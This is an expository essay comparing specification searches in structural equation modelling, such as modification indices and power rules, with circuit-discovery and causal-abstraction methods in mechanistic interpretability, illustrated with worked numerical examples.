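# Specification search when fitting causal graphs to neural networks: what structural equation modelling learned and what carries over

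## Two ways of fitting a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Two research fields fit such graphs to evidence. In structural equation modelling, which is used in psychology and the other social sciences, a researcher measures several things in a sample of people and asks which graph could have produced the correlations among them. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, the graph describes how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In both fields, a researcher's first graph often fits badly, so the researcher changes it until it fits better. Structural equation modellers call this a specification search, and since the 1980s they have studied how it can mislead.

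### A structural equation model with three variables

Suppose a researcher records three things about the same people: hours of sleep, attention the next morning, and the score on a test. The hypothesis is that sleep affects attention, that attention affects the score, and that sleep has no other route to the score. As a path diagram this is

sleep → attention → score

and the diagram stands for two equations:

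attention = β₁ · sleep + e₁

score = β₂ · attention + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects attention and the score. The researcher assumes that e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to sleep and to each other.

A free parameter is a quantity that the program estimates from the data. This model has five: β₁, β₂, the variance of sleep, and the variances of e₁ and e₂. A fixed parameter is one the researcher sets beforehand, nearly always to zero. The direct arrow from sleep to score is fixed at zero, and that missing arrow is most of the hypothesis. Boomsma (2000), in *Reporting Analyses of Covariance Structures*, insists that absent paths matter as much as present ones and that authors should justify both.

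The missing arrow has a testable consequence. If sleep affects the score only through attention, the correlation between sleep and score must equal the product of the other two correlations. If sleep and attention correlate at 0.5, and attention and score at 0.6, the model implies a correlation of 0.30 between sleep and score. If the sample shows 0.45, either the model is wrong or the difference is due to sampling error.

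Bentler and Dudgeon (1996), in *Covariance Structure Analysis*, set out how to turn such a gap into a test. Write S for the table of variances and covariances in the sample (a covariance is a correlation before rescaling) and Σ(θ) for the table that the model implies when its free parameters take the values θ. A discrepancy function F[S, Σ(θ)] is zero when the two tables agree and positive otherwise. The program finds the θ that makes F as small as possible, and the misfit statistic is

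T = n · F(minimum), where n is the sample size minus one.

If the model is correct, the sample is large and the variables are normally distributed, T follows a chi-square distribution with p(p + 1)/2 − q degrees of freedom, where p is the number of measured variables and q is the number of free parameters. Three variables give six variances and covariances, so five free parameters leave one degree of freedom, which corresponds to the single prediction about sleep and score.

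With the correlations above and the usual maximum likelihood version of F, the minimum of F is about 0.048. For 201 people, T is 9.60, so the model fails: when a model is correct, T exceeds 3.84 in only one sample in twenty. For 51 people, the same correlations give a T of 2.40, and the model passes. A small chi-square is therefore weak evidence for a model, since a wrong model can also produce one if the sample is small. Breckler (1990), in *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, also notes that in a large sample the test is sensitive to trivial differences.

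If the researcher now frees the direct arrow, the model has six parameters for six variances and covariances. With no degrees of freedom left, it fits any data perfectly and so predicts nothing. Programs help with such changes by printing a modification index for each fixed parameter, which estimates how far chi-square would drop if that parameter were freed.

Many structural equation models also contain latent variables, such as anxiety, which nobody measures directly. Extra arrows connect each latent variable to the questionnaire items used to measure it indirectly, and the strengths of these arrows are called loadings.

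### From testing a model to searching for one

The statistician Karl Jöreskog wrote LISREL, the first widely used program for fitting structural equation models, with Dag Sörbom. He distinguished three situations in which researchers use these models. In the strictly confirmatory situation, the researcher states one model, collects data, and accepts or rejects the model. When comparing alternatives, the researcher states several models beforehand and sees which fits the same data best. When generating a model, the researcher starts with one that fits badly, then alters it and retests it on the same data until the fit is adequate.

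In the model-generating situation, a specification search changes a model's structure in response to its fit, producing a respecified model. According to *An overview of structural equation modeling*, the idea goes back to Leamer, and MacCallum later applied it to structural equation models. A search can run forward, adding missing parameters to a sparse model, or backward, removing unnecessary parameters from a larger one.

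Model generating is also the most common approach in the literature, according to *Structural equation and log-linear modeling*, which compares two methods on data about caregivers' health, because researchers seldom have two serious rival models to compare. Some researchers do choose to compare models. *An examination of the internal consistency and structure of the Statistical Anxiety Rating Scale* did so because modifications that come from the data may not hold in other samples. An earlier team had improved the fit for the same questionnaire by adding 13 correlations between error terms and moving one item to a different factor.

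*Depression and Anxiety in Times of COVID-19*, a study of coping, loneliness and academic performance, shows how much a specification search can change fit statistics. The initial model had a chi-square of 664.98. The researchers changed the model four times, tested each version on the same data, and reached a chi-square of 90.81. The ratios of chi-square to degrees of freedom imply that the degrees of freedom also fell, from about 89 to about 34. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer predictions that could fail, though misfit per degree of freedom also dropped, from 7.47 to 2.67.

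Researchers still run such searches, sometimes on a larger scale and more openly. *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* (2026) screened 216 candidate models, of which 76 met the usual threshold for statistical significance. After correction for the number of tests, 30 indirect-effect tests remained significant, but none of the 124 interaction tests did. The researchers labelled the surviving model exploratory because they had chosen its structure after inspecting the data.

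That label matters because T follows a chi-square distribution only if the researcher fixed the model before seeing the data. If the same data have shaped the model, a good value of T may reflect accidents of the sample. Breckler argues that using one data set both to modify a model and to evaluate it undermines the whole logic of confirmatory analysis.

### Circuits and patching

For neural networks, the standard example is a sentence with its last word missing: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader would add "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how the model does this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still lists the example among the widely studied ones.

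GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, components that carry information from one word position to another, for instance from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The nodes of the network's computation graph are such components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the output of the first feeds into the second. A circuit is a subgraph that the researcher claims is responsible for a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, which amounts to 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a word position. They proposed that it finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and then outputs the one that is left.

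Testing a claim of this kind requires a numerical measure of the behaviour. The network gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

Researchers then use patching to find which components the behaviour depends on. They record one head's activation (the numbers it outputs) on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They then run the network on the Mary-and-John sentence, replace that head's activation with the recorded numbers, and let the later layers recompute. If the logit difference collapses relative to the unpatched run, the head was carrying information required for the task. A finer variant,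 path patching, changes only what the head sends along chosen edges.

Faithfulness applies the same idea to everything outside the circuit at once. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's activation with its average over three-name sentences from the same template, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. The logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 in the full network to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They measured this with the network's other main components, its MLP layers, still running. They used averages because setting activations to zero, the more obvious way to remove a head, had given noisy results.

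### Matching an algorithm to a network's states

A circuit shows where in a network a computation takes place. To show what the network computes there, a researcher can write down a small algorithm and test whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects.

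*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c, with a group of units, L, encoding the inner variable a + b. A single swap tests this hypothesis.

On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm's inner sum is 3 and its output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the inner sum is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set the inner sum to 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same swap in the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L, then run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite L with the recorded activations. If the network outputs 12, it matches the algorithm on this swap.

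An output of 6 would instead suggest that L plays no part in the addition, 15 that L already holds the total of all three numbers, and 9 that it holds only one of the first two. One match proves little, because exact abstraction requires agreement on every ordered pair of inputs, and digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. It also requires a similar check for the place where the network stores c.

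The same test applies to the sentence about the drink. Here the inner variable is the repeated name, which the algorithm discards before outputting the other name. In the original prompt the repeated name is John, so the algorithm outputs Mary. If the variable instead takes its value from a second prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the algorithm discards Mary and outputs John. The network should also output John after the corresponding swap of activations.

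Such a swap requires an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the network's state stands for which variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this map as a division of the network's units into groups, one for each variable and one for the units with no counterpart, together with a translation from each variable's group of activations into that variable's values. When a variable may be spread across many units, researchers can learn the map by gradient descent, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS).

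Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a miniature case in which correct behaviour and a correct match come apart. Their network computes "x₁ and x₂", with true as 1 and false as 0. It has two inner units:

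unit 1 = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂

unit 2 = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂

and it outputs true when their sum exceeds 1. It answers all four possible inputs correctly. The hypothesis is that unit 1 stands for x₁ and unit 2 for x₂. Take the input (false, true) and give unit 1 the value it has on (true, false). The algorithm now has true and true, hence true. The network has 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, hence false. Of the 32 possible swaps six fail like this one, and IIA is 81.25%. If both inputs of every swap were identical, IIA would reduce to ordinary accuracy and the network would score 100%.

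These definitions remain in use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, relies on IIA and DAS.

### What corresponds to what

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper from within interpretability, supports the comparison between the two fields. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a set of parameters in a statistical model, inferred from traces of the computation. On that view, an interpretability method is an estimator, and the questions statisticians ask about estimators apply to it.

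| | Structural equation model | Circuit | Algorithm and alignment map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Variances and covariances in a sample of people | Outputs on a set of prompts, with and without patching | Outputs after swaps between pairs of inputs |
| Hypothesis | The path diagram, above all its missing arrows | The subgraph, and the claim that the rest hardly matters for the behaviour | The algorithm, and the claim that certain states stand for its variables |
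| Free choices | Which parameters are free, and their values | Which nodes and edges to keep, and what to put in place of the rest | The algorithm's inner variables, and the alignment map |
| Measure of fit | Chi-square with its degrees of freedom (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | IIA (higher is better) |

An alignment map is roughly analogous to the loadings in a structural equation model, since both connect a variable in the hypothesis to measurable quantities.

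The correspondence is weakest in the last row. Freeing a parameter in a structural equation model lowers chi-square but also uses up a degree of freedom, so the model makes one fewer prediction. Faithfulness and IIA have no built-in penalty for flexibility. The full network, taken as its own circuit, is 100% faithful but explains nothing, much like the three-variable model with every arrow free. To address this, Wang and colleagues added a separate minimality requirement, under which each head in the circuit must make a demonstrable difference.

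Jöreskog's situations also describe work on neural networks fairly well. Wang and colleagues' approach was model generating. They built their circuit backward from the output, first finding the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those. The 2021 procedure of Geiger and colleagues starts out more confirmatory, with an algorithm written down beforehand, but then searches many places in the network where the algorithm's variables might be represented.

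Three differences affect how far the older field's lessons apply. The most basic is that the network's graph is known. People fit a path diagram for sleep, attention and test scores because nobody has the true one, whereas anyone can list every node, edge and weight in GPT-2 small. Researchers still don't know which simpler description of the network is accurate, and both fields need such a description even when the underlying facts are known. Bentler and Dudgeon remark that even a researcher who knew the population's covariances exactly would still need a simplifying model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues start from the same position with networks, where the low-level causal facts are all available but do not by themselves give anyone understanding. A circuit search cannot add a connection that the network lacks, but it can drop one that matters, and a researcher can still attribute the wrong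 algorithm to the right graph.

Researchers can also intervene on a network's units. Breckler warns that causal conclusions from a structural equation model rest on something outside the analysis, such as control over the independent variables. Patching data come from such control, which is exact and repeatable. But patching can put a network in a state that no input produces, as the failed swap in the "and" network did when it set the two units to 0.45 and 0.50. Behaviour in such a state is good evidence about the wiring but less direct evidence about what the network does in ordinary use.

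Finally, new inputs take almost no effort to produce. A survey researcher with 51 respondents may have to make do with those, whereas Wang and colleagues could generate 100,000 sentences by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates. Generating more sentences from the same templates averages out the chance effects of particular names, but not those of the templates' wording.

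## How a modification index proposes a change to a model

When the model of sleep, attention and test scores fails, a researcher has few places to look for the fault, but most models have far more. *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?* (Saris, Satorra and van der Veld, 2009) re-examines a model of how Dutch pupils end up in different types of secondary school. The model has seven measured variables, and the paper lists 44 fixed parameters that a researcher could free. Testing each one separately would require fitting 44 more models. Modification indices estimate the results of all those fits from the one the researcher already has. Sörbom (1989), in *Model Modification*, offers the index as a guide when the number of possible changes is overwhelming.

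### The search step by step

A search by modification index usually runs as follows.

1. Fit the model. If the fit is poor, go on.
2. Compute a modification index for every fixed parameter.
3. Free the parameter with the largest index, provided the change makes theoretical sense. If it does not, consider the next largest.
4. Refit the model and return to step 2. Stop when the fit is acceptable, or when no remaining index is both significant and plausible.

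An index counts as significant if it exceeds 3.84, the cutoff for one degree of freedom. *Evaluating Local Model Misspecification with Modification Indices in Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling* (Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen, 2025) describes much the same procedure. The procedure does not adjust for the number of indices inspected, as *Modification Indices for Diagnostic Classification Models* (2020) points out. The tutorial for lavaan, a free program for fitting these models, shows how to print the five largest indices in order, so step 3 can start from the top row of the table.

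Researchers free one parameter per round because a single change can lower several high indices. *Factor Analysis of the Classroom Assessment Scoring System*, a study of German preschools, gives this reason.

*Mediating role of occupational stress and job satisfaction*, a study of quality of life among Chinese civil servants, reports three rounds of modification. In each round, the researchers freed a covariance between two error terms, which lets two questionnaire items covary in a way that the rest of the model does not explain. The comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1, measures how much better a model fits than one where all the variables are unrelated. It rose from 0.880 to 0.901, then to 0.915 and 0.925, a smaller gain each time. The researchers stopped there and judged the fit good, although the chi-square test still rejected the final model.

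The theoretical check in step 3 is the main limit on this procedure, but it is weak. Cribbie (2000), in *Evaluating the importance of individual parameters in structural equation modeling*, repeats a question from the methodologist James Steiger: how many researchers would be unable to think of a justification for freeing a parameter? Cribbie notes that of 37 published studies that acknowledged modifying their models, only one rejected a change because it made no theoretical sense.

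### Deriving the index

Let d be the value of a parameter that the model fixes at zero. Let F(d) be the smallest misfit the program could reach with that value, once all the free parameters have readjusted. Close to d = 0, a parabola approximates F:

F(d) ≈ F(0) + g·d + ½·h·d²

Here g is the slope of F at zero, and h is its curvature. A slope near zero means that the restriction does little harm. A steep slope means that even a small move away from zero would improve the fit. The parabola reaches its lowest point at

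expected parameter change = −g/h

and F is lower there by g²/(2h). Since the misfit statistic T is n times F, chi-square should fall by about

modification index = n·g²/(2h).

Both g and h come from derivatives at the fitted model, so nobody has to free the parameter to compute them.

The curvature h has to account for the other parameters, which shift when one is freed. Suppose the model has a single free parameter. Write c for the curvature in the fixed parameter with the free one held constant, a for the curvature in the free parameter, and b for the cross-derivative, which measures how far a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Then h = c − b²/a. With many free parameters, a becomes a matrix and b a vector, but the formula has the same form. The lavaan source file for this calculation, *R/lav_modification.R*, uses that form, with a credit to a 1987 article in which Saris,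 Satorra and Sörbom introduced the expected parameter change. Sörbom presents accounting for the shift in the other parameters as the improvement over the index in LISREL V, an earlier version of the LISREL program.

In the sample of 201 people, g for the missing arrow from sleep to score is −0.469 and c is 3.125. If the other parameters stayed fixed, the index would be 7.0 and the expected strength of the arrow 0.15. But adding this arrow weakens the arrow from attention to score from 0.6 to 0.5. Allowing for that lowers the curvature to 2.344, which raises the index to 9.4 and the expected strength to 0.20. When the researcher frees the missing arrow, chi-square drops by 9.6 and the estimated strength is 0.20.

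Both versions remain in use. By default, the R package umx changes only the tested parameter because this is faster, but it can readjust the others on request, according to R-universe's guide *modification indices*. *Applying Permutation Tests and Multivariate Modification Indices to Configurally Invariant Models* describes the index in general as assuming that the other estimates stay unchanged, which is true of the older version but not of Sörbom's. Anyone comparing indices from two programs has to check which version each one reports.

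### Large indices from small errors

The simplest case has two standardised variables with a sample correlation of r, and a model that wrongly fixes their correlation at zero. Let ρ be the model's correlation when it is free to vary. For ρ near zero, the maximum likelihood misfit is about ρ² − 2rρ plus a constant. Its slope at zero is g = −2r and its curvature is h = 2. The expected parameter change is therefore r, the sample correlation, and the index is n·(2r)²/4, or n·r².

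A correlation of 0.15 with n = 200 gives an index of 4.5, and a correlation of 0.05 with n = 2,000 gives 5.0. Both pass the cutoff of 3.84. The second index is larger, although its correlation is a third of the size and accounts for 0.25% of the variance.

Within one data set, n is the same for every parameter, so sample size cannot distort the ranking. The curvature h can distort it, because the index equals n·h/2 times the square of the expected change and h differs from one parameter to the next. In the Dutch school model, one fixed parameter had an index of 68.8 and an expected change of 0.00 to two decimals, while another had an index of 18.7 and an expected change of −0.68.

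Saris, Satorra and van der Veld isolate the effect with two constructed examples, each with 400 people. In the first, two error terms have a true covariance of 0.2, which the researcher fixes at zero. The index for that mistake is 3.2 if an unrelated arrow in the model has a strength of 0.1, and 20.3 if that arrow has a strength of 0.9. A search would miss the mistake when the arrow is weak, even though the mistake is the same size in both cases. In the second example, two latent variables correlate at 0.95 and the researcher treats them as one, a simplification that few would object to. The index for this simplification rises from 1.1 to 18.1 as the loadings rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so better questionnaires make a harmless simplification look worse.

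### Adding effect size and power

One response is to look at the expected parameter change as well. In 1990 Kaplan proposed using the expected change to guide the search and the modification index to assess statistical power, the probability that a test detects an error of a given size. Kaplan had compared the two statistics on existing data sets a year earlier. Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen recount that large modification indices in that comparison tended to point to improbable parameters, while large expected changes tended to point to plausible ones.

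The raw expected change depends on units, so an arrow from sleep to score looks 60 times weaker if the researcher records sleep in minutes instead of hours. Kaplan's partial standardisation did not fully remove this dependence, and Chou and Bentler later recommended standardising every variable. The expected change is also noisy. In the first constructed example, where the index was 3.2, the expected change matched the true value of 0.2, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.42. Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen tested a Bayesian version of both statistics on 30,000 simulated data sets and found that the largest standardised expected change picked out omitted parameters less well than the largest index did. This counts against ranking candidates by expected change alone.

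Saris, Satorra and van der Veld combine the index, the expected change and power in one rule. The standard error σ of the expected change follows from numbers the program already prints:

σ = |expected parameter change| / √(modification index)

The researcher then chooses δ, the smallest error worth correcting, and computes the probability that the index would exceed 3.84 if the true value were δ. This probability is the test's power, and it depends only on δ/σ. The suggested δ is 0.1 for standardised arrows and error correlations and 0.4 for loadings, and power above 0.75 counts as high, though these values are admittedly rather arbitrary.

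With two variables, σ is 1/√n, and four sample correlations illustrate every branch of the rule with δ = 0.1.

| Correlation | n | Index | Power | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 200 | 4.5 | 0.29 | Misspecified: significant despite low power |
| 0.10 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.29 | Inconclusive: not significant, but power is low |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 0.99 | Significant with high power, so inspect the expected change: 0.05 is too small to matter |
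| 0.03 | 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.99 | Not misspecified: not significant despite high power |

The rule distinguishes the two correlations, which the index alone could not do. It also prevents the common mistake of reading a small index as proof that a parameter is zero.

The rule's treatment of the top row is more debatable. It assumes that an insensitive test gives a significant result only when the error is sizeable. With n = 200, an estimated correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant, so every significant estimate exceeds 0.1, but the true correlation may not. A true correlation of 0.1 is significant only when the estimate is too high, and a true correlation of zero is still significant in one sample in twenty. The function *miPowerFit*, in the R package semTools, provides both the rule and a more cautious alternative, which puts a 90% confidence interval around the expected change and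 compares it with the range from −δ to δ. For the correlation of 0.15, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27, which is only partly inside that range, so the result is inconclusive. For 0.05 with n = 2,000, it runs from 0.01 to 0.09, which is entirely inside, so the error counts as trivial.

The lavaan source file includes the power rule with a default δ of 0.1, but according to a programmer's comment there, the calculation uses unstandardised values. A researcher who accepts the default may therefore be testing for a very large effect or a negligible one, depending on the scale of the variables.

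### Why indices hold only one at a time

Each index applies to a single change to the current model, and indices for different changes can reflect the same misfit. In the sleep model, freeing the covariance between the error terms e₁ and e₂ instead of the direct arrow also has an index of 9.4. The two indices add up to 18.8, although the model's entire chi-square is 9.6. Either change alone makes the fit perfect, so the other cannot improve it further.

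The sum of the indices is sometimes close to the actual fall in chi-square. *Retention Intention of Clinical Nurses Returning from Parental Leave in South Korea* freed two error covariances with indices of 25.8 and 18.5, which sum to 44.3, and chi-square fell by 47.1. One covariance linked two items about positive affect and the other linked two items about leaving the profession, so the two changes overlapped little. Researchers can't rely on this, and lavaan has a separate function that tests several changes together. *Modification Indices and EPC’s for Equality Constraints* demonstrates it with two arrows into a child's anxiety.

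In the Dutch school model, 28 of the 44 indices exceeded the cutoff of 3.84. The model had only nine degrees of freedom, so those 28 indices could not all reflect separate misspecifications. The largest, 95.5, was for the measurement error in scholastic achievement, which the original model had fixed at zero. Saris and colleagues used substantive arguments to respecify the model, making achievement a latent variable and treating the recorded score as the teacher's evaluation of it. Chi-square fell from 161 with nine degrees of freedom to 3.88 with five. Only one of the new model's 59 indices exceeded the cutoff, at 3.85. Saris and colleagues still decline to call the model correct, because the power was too low to decide about 18 of the 59 parameters.

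The expected parameter change has the same limitation. It estimates the true value of a parameter only if the model's other restrictions are approximately correct, and the model's poor fit is a reason to doubt that they are.

### Error covariances in place of missing arrows

The two repairs to the sleep model fit equally well but have different meanings. With the direct arrow, sleep affects the score both directly, with a strength of 0.20, and through attention, whose effect on the score is 0.50. With the error covariance, estimated at −0.30, sleep affects the score only through attention, whose effect is 0.90. The power rule can't be used to choose between the repairs because it marks both fixed parameters as misspecified. A researcher attached to the original hypothesis has a motive to choose the covariance, because it leaves the direct arrow out of the path diagram. If sleep does affect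 the score directly, this choice hides that effect and nearly doubles the estimated effect of attention.

The manual for Stata, a commercial statistics program, includes an example of a similar choice. In *Example 5 — Modification indices*, the largest index is for an omitted covariance between two latent variables, Affective and Cognitive. A direct path between them was another possible remedy, but the manual notes that it might have invalidated the theory under study. The original researchers instead proposed a further latent variable underlying both.

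Adding an error covariance is sometimes the right change. In the first constructed example of Saris, Satorra and van der Veld, the true model has an error covariance of 0.2, and a researcher who leaves it out finds an effect of 0.2 between two variables when the true effect is zero. A missing path elsewhere in that model has exactly the same modification index as the covariance, so the researcher has to use knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

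In practice, researchers often make little use of that knowledge. *On the Meaning of Within-Factor Correlated Measurement Errors* (1984) warned that freeing error covariances without a theoretical reason merely improves the fit and obscures a more meaningful structure. Hermida (2015), in *The problem of allowing correlated errors in structural equation modeling*, reviewed how often researchers did this and why, and still found that theory usually couldn't justify it. Researchers do it partly because it seems harmless, since few hypotheses concern error covariances. Fan (2010), in *Impact of Measurement Model Modification on Structural Parameter Integrity*, cites a 1988 analysis that added 77 of them before examining the effects of interest.

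Fan tested whether such additions are harmless. The simulated population had three latent variables in a chain, each affecting the next with a strength of 0.6, and nine measured items. Two items also loaded weakly on a second latent variable. No error terms covaried, so any error covariance a search added was false. Fan drew 1,400 samples at each of four sizes, fitted correct and incorrect models, and freed error covariances according to the modification indices.

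Even when the fitted model was correct, the search added about 1.2 false covariances per sample if it could link any two items. When the fitted model left out both weak loadings, the number rose from 1.6 in samples of 100 to 3.1 in samples of 800. It rose because the missing loadings caused real misfit, which the search detected more reliably in larger samples and repaired by adding covariances instead of the loadings.

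Adding the false covariances did reduce some of the bias. In samples of 800, omitting the two loadings had inflated the estimated effects to 0.661 and 0.653. After the search they were 0.653 and 0.611, so the second was nearly right but the first had hardly changed. The estimates also varied more from sample to sample, with standard errors up to 17% higher for this model. These effects are small, and Fan's data were normally distributed, which real questionnaire data often are not.

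## How circuit discovery decides which edges to keep

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its components, so researchers soon wrote programs to do the searching. Like a structural equation modeller with 44 fixed parameters, but on a larger scale, these programs have to work out how each change would affect the fit without trying every combination.

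### Removing one edge at a time

The first widely used program of this kind was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC takes a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. It measures fit by the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and the subgraph's, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical.

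1. Start with the full graph.
2. Begin at the output node and work back towards the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure the KL divergence again.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

One test behaviour was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this behaviour, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

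In structural equation modelling terms, this is a backward search. It compares each subgraph only with the previous one, so τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ at 0.01, a thousand removals that each add 0.001 to the divergence would all pass, raising it by 1 in total. An algorithm in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids this by checking after every removal that the whole circuit still meets a fixed standard of faithfulness. It goes through the components repeatedly until removing any one of them would violate that standard.

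### Estimating every removal at once

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of removing each edge from just two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields slopes. For each edge,

score = (activation on the corrupted prompt − activation on the original prompt) × slope

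where the slope says how fast the output measure changes with that activation, starting from the intact network. Suppose an edge carries 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the slope of the logit difference is 0.4. The score is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6, so removing the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.6. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

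EAP's scores are rough estimates. Syed and colleagues compared them with the measured effects of patching each edge in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores explained 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice too large. EAP still matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept did better than EAP alone, so it makes sense to screen edges quickly with EAP and then test the remaining ones by patching.

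EAP's main source of error is that it looks at the slope in only one place. An output measure can be flat around the intact network and steep further along, and EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single slope with an average:

score = (corrupted activation − original activation) × (1/m) · (slope₁ + … + slopeₘ)

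EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to edge attribution patching (EAP), takes the slopes at m evenly spaced points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the original one. In experiments, m = 5 was enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

The largest gaps occurred on a subject-verb agreement task, where EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty after the clean-up step. EAP judged each edge individually, and the edges it selected did not form a working path because they led out of heads that had no selected edges leading in. A head without inputs carries no information about the prompt, so the clean-up step deleted it.

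### Learning all the edges together

A further family of methods treats the choice of edges as something to optimise. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, attach a mask z between 0 and 1 to every edge, and let the edge pass on

z × original activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation.

When every mask is 1, the masked network is the same as the full network. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once while the network's weights stay frozen. It minimises the KL divergence from the full network plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, masks above a cutoff such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

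Bhaskar and colleagues argue that ACDC and EAP do not account for how edges interact, whereas a joint search can. On Mary-and-John sentences built from many templates, their circuits needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's circuits for the same faithfulness. They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits that matched the full model's performance on a logic task with 0.04% of its edges.

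### Which methods lead now

All four methods date from 2023 and 2024, and EAP-IG is still the usual standard. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averages the distance from perfect faithfulness. Zero is the best score, and randomly chosen edges score around 0.7. The version of EAP-IG described above did slightly better than the others overall, with its eleven scores across models and tasks averaging 0.07, against 0.08 for plain EAP. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still names it as the best performer on the benchmark. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also calls EAP-IG the state of the art, and proposes a successor, CEAP, whose circuits vary less from one sample of prompts to another.

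*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask method on fourteen tasks, with circuit size held fixed, and found a similar but less uniform pattern. It scored each circuit by how often it gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for thirteen of the tasks meant the full network's answer. EAP-IG came first on all ten tasks in small models built around a known mechanism, but on only one of the four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models, the Mary-and-John sentences.

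Exact patching measures the effect of removing each edge, which EAP only estimates, yet surprisingly it does not always score better in the MIB benchmark. On the Mary-and-John task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best result there, but 0.49 in the language model Qwen-2.5, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.03. Exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer prompts, which Mueller and colleagues suggest hurt its performance. They add that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. If so, a more accurate score for each edge will not necessarily give a better circuit.

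### Edge scores and modification indices

An EAP score and a modification index both use derivatives at the current model to predict the effect of a change before it is made. Each score is for a single change, with the rest of the graph unchanged.

A modification index uses both the slope and the curvature of the misfit, because the new value of the freed parameter is unknown. When a program removes an edge, the size of the step is known from the difference between two recorded activations. The slope alone then gives a usable estimate of the effect of removing the edge, though ignoring the curvature introduces error.

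This shortcut fails when the output measure is the KL divergence from the full network. That divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been removed, so its slope there is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using measures such as the logit difference, while EAP-IG avoids it by taking slopes at other points. A structural equation modeller who wants to remove a free parameter has the same problem, since the misfit is at its minimum and its slope is zero. The modeller therefore has to use the curvature to estimate how much the removal would worsen the fit.

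Most circuit searches prune the full network, whereas a search by modification index adds to a sparse model. The typical mistake in pruning is to drop something real, while the typical mistake in adding is to include something false, like the error covariances in Fan's simulations. The algorithm in *LAWFUL* (2026) is an exception among circuit searches because it starts from an empty circuit and adds whichever component helps most until the circuit reaches a target score. It then prunes the result in eight random orders and keeps the smallest version.

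### Two redundant edges

The effect of direction is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Conmy and colleagues describe a unit that needs only one of its two inputs:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

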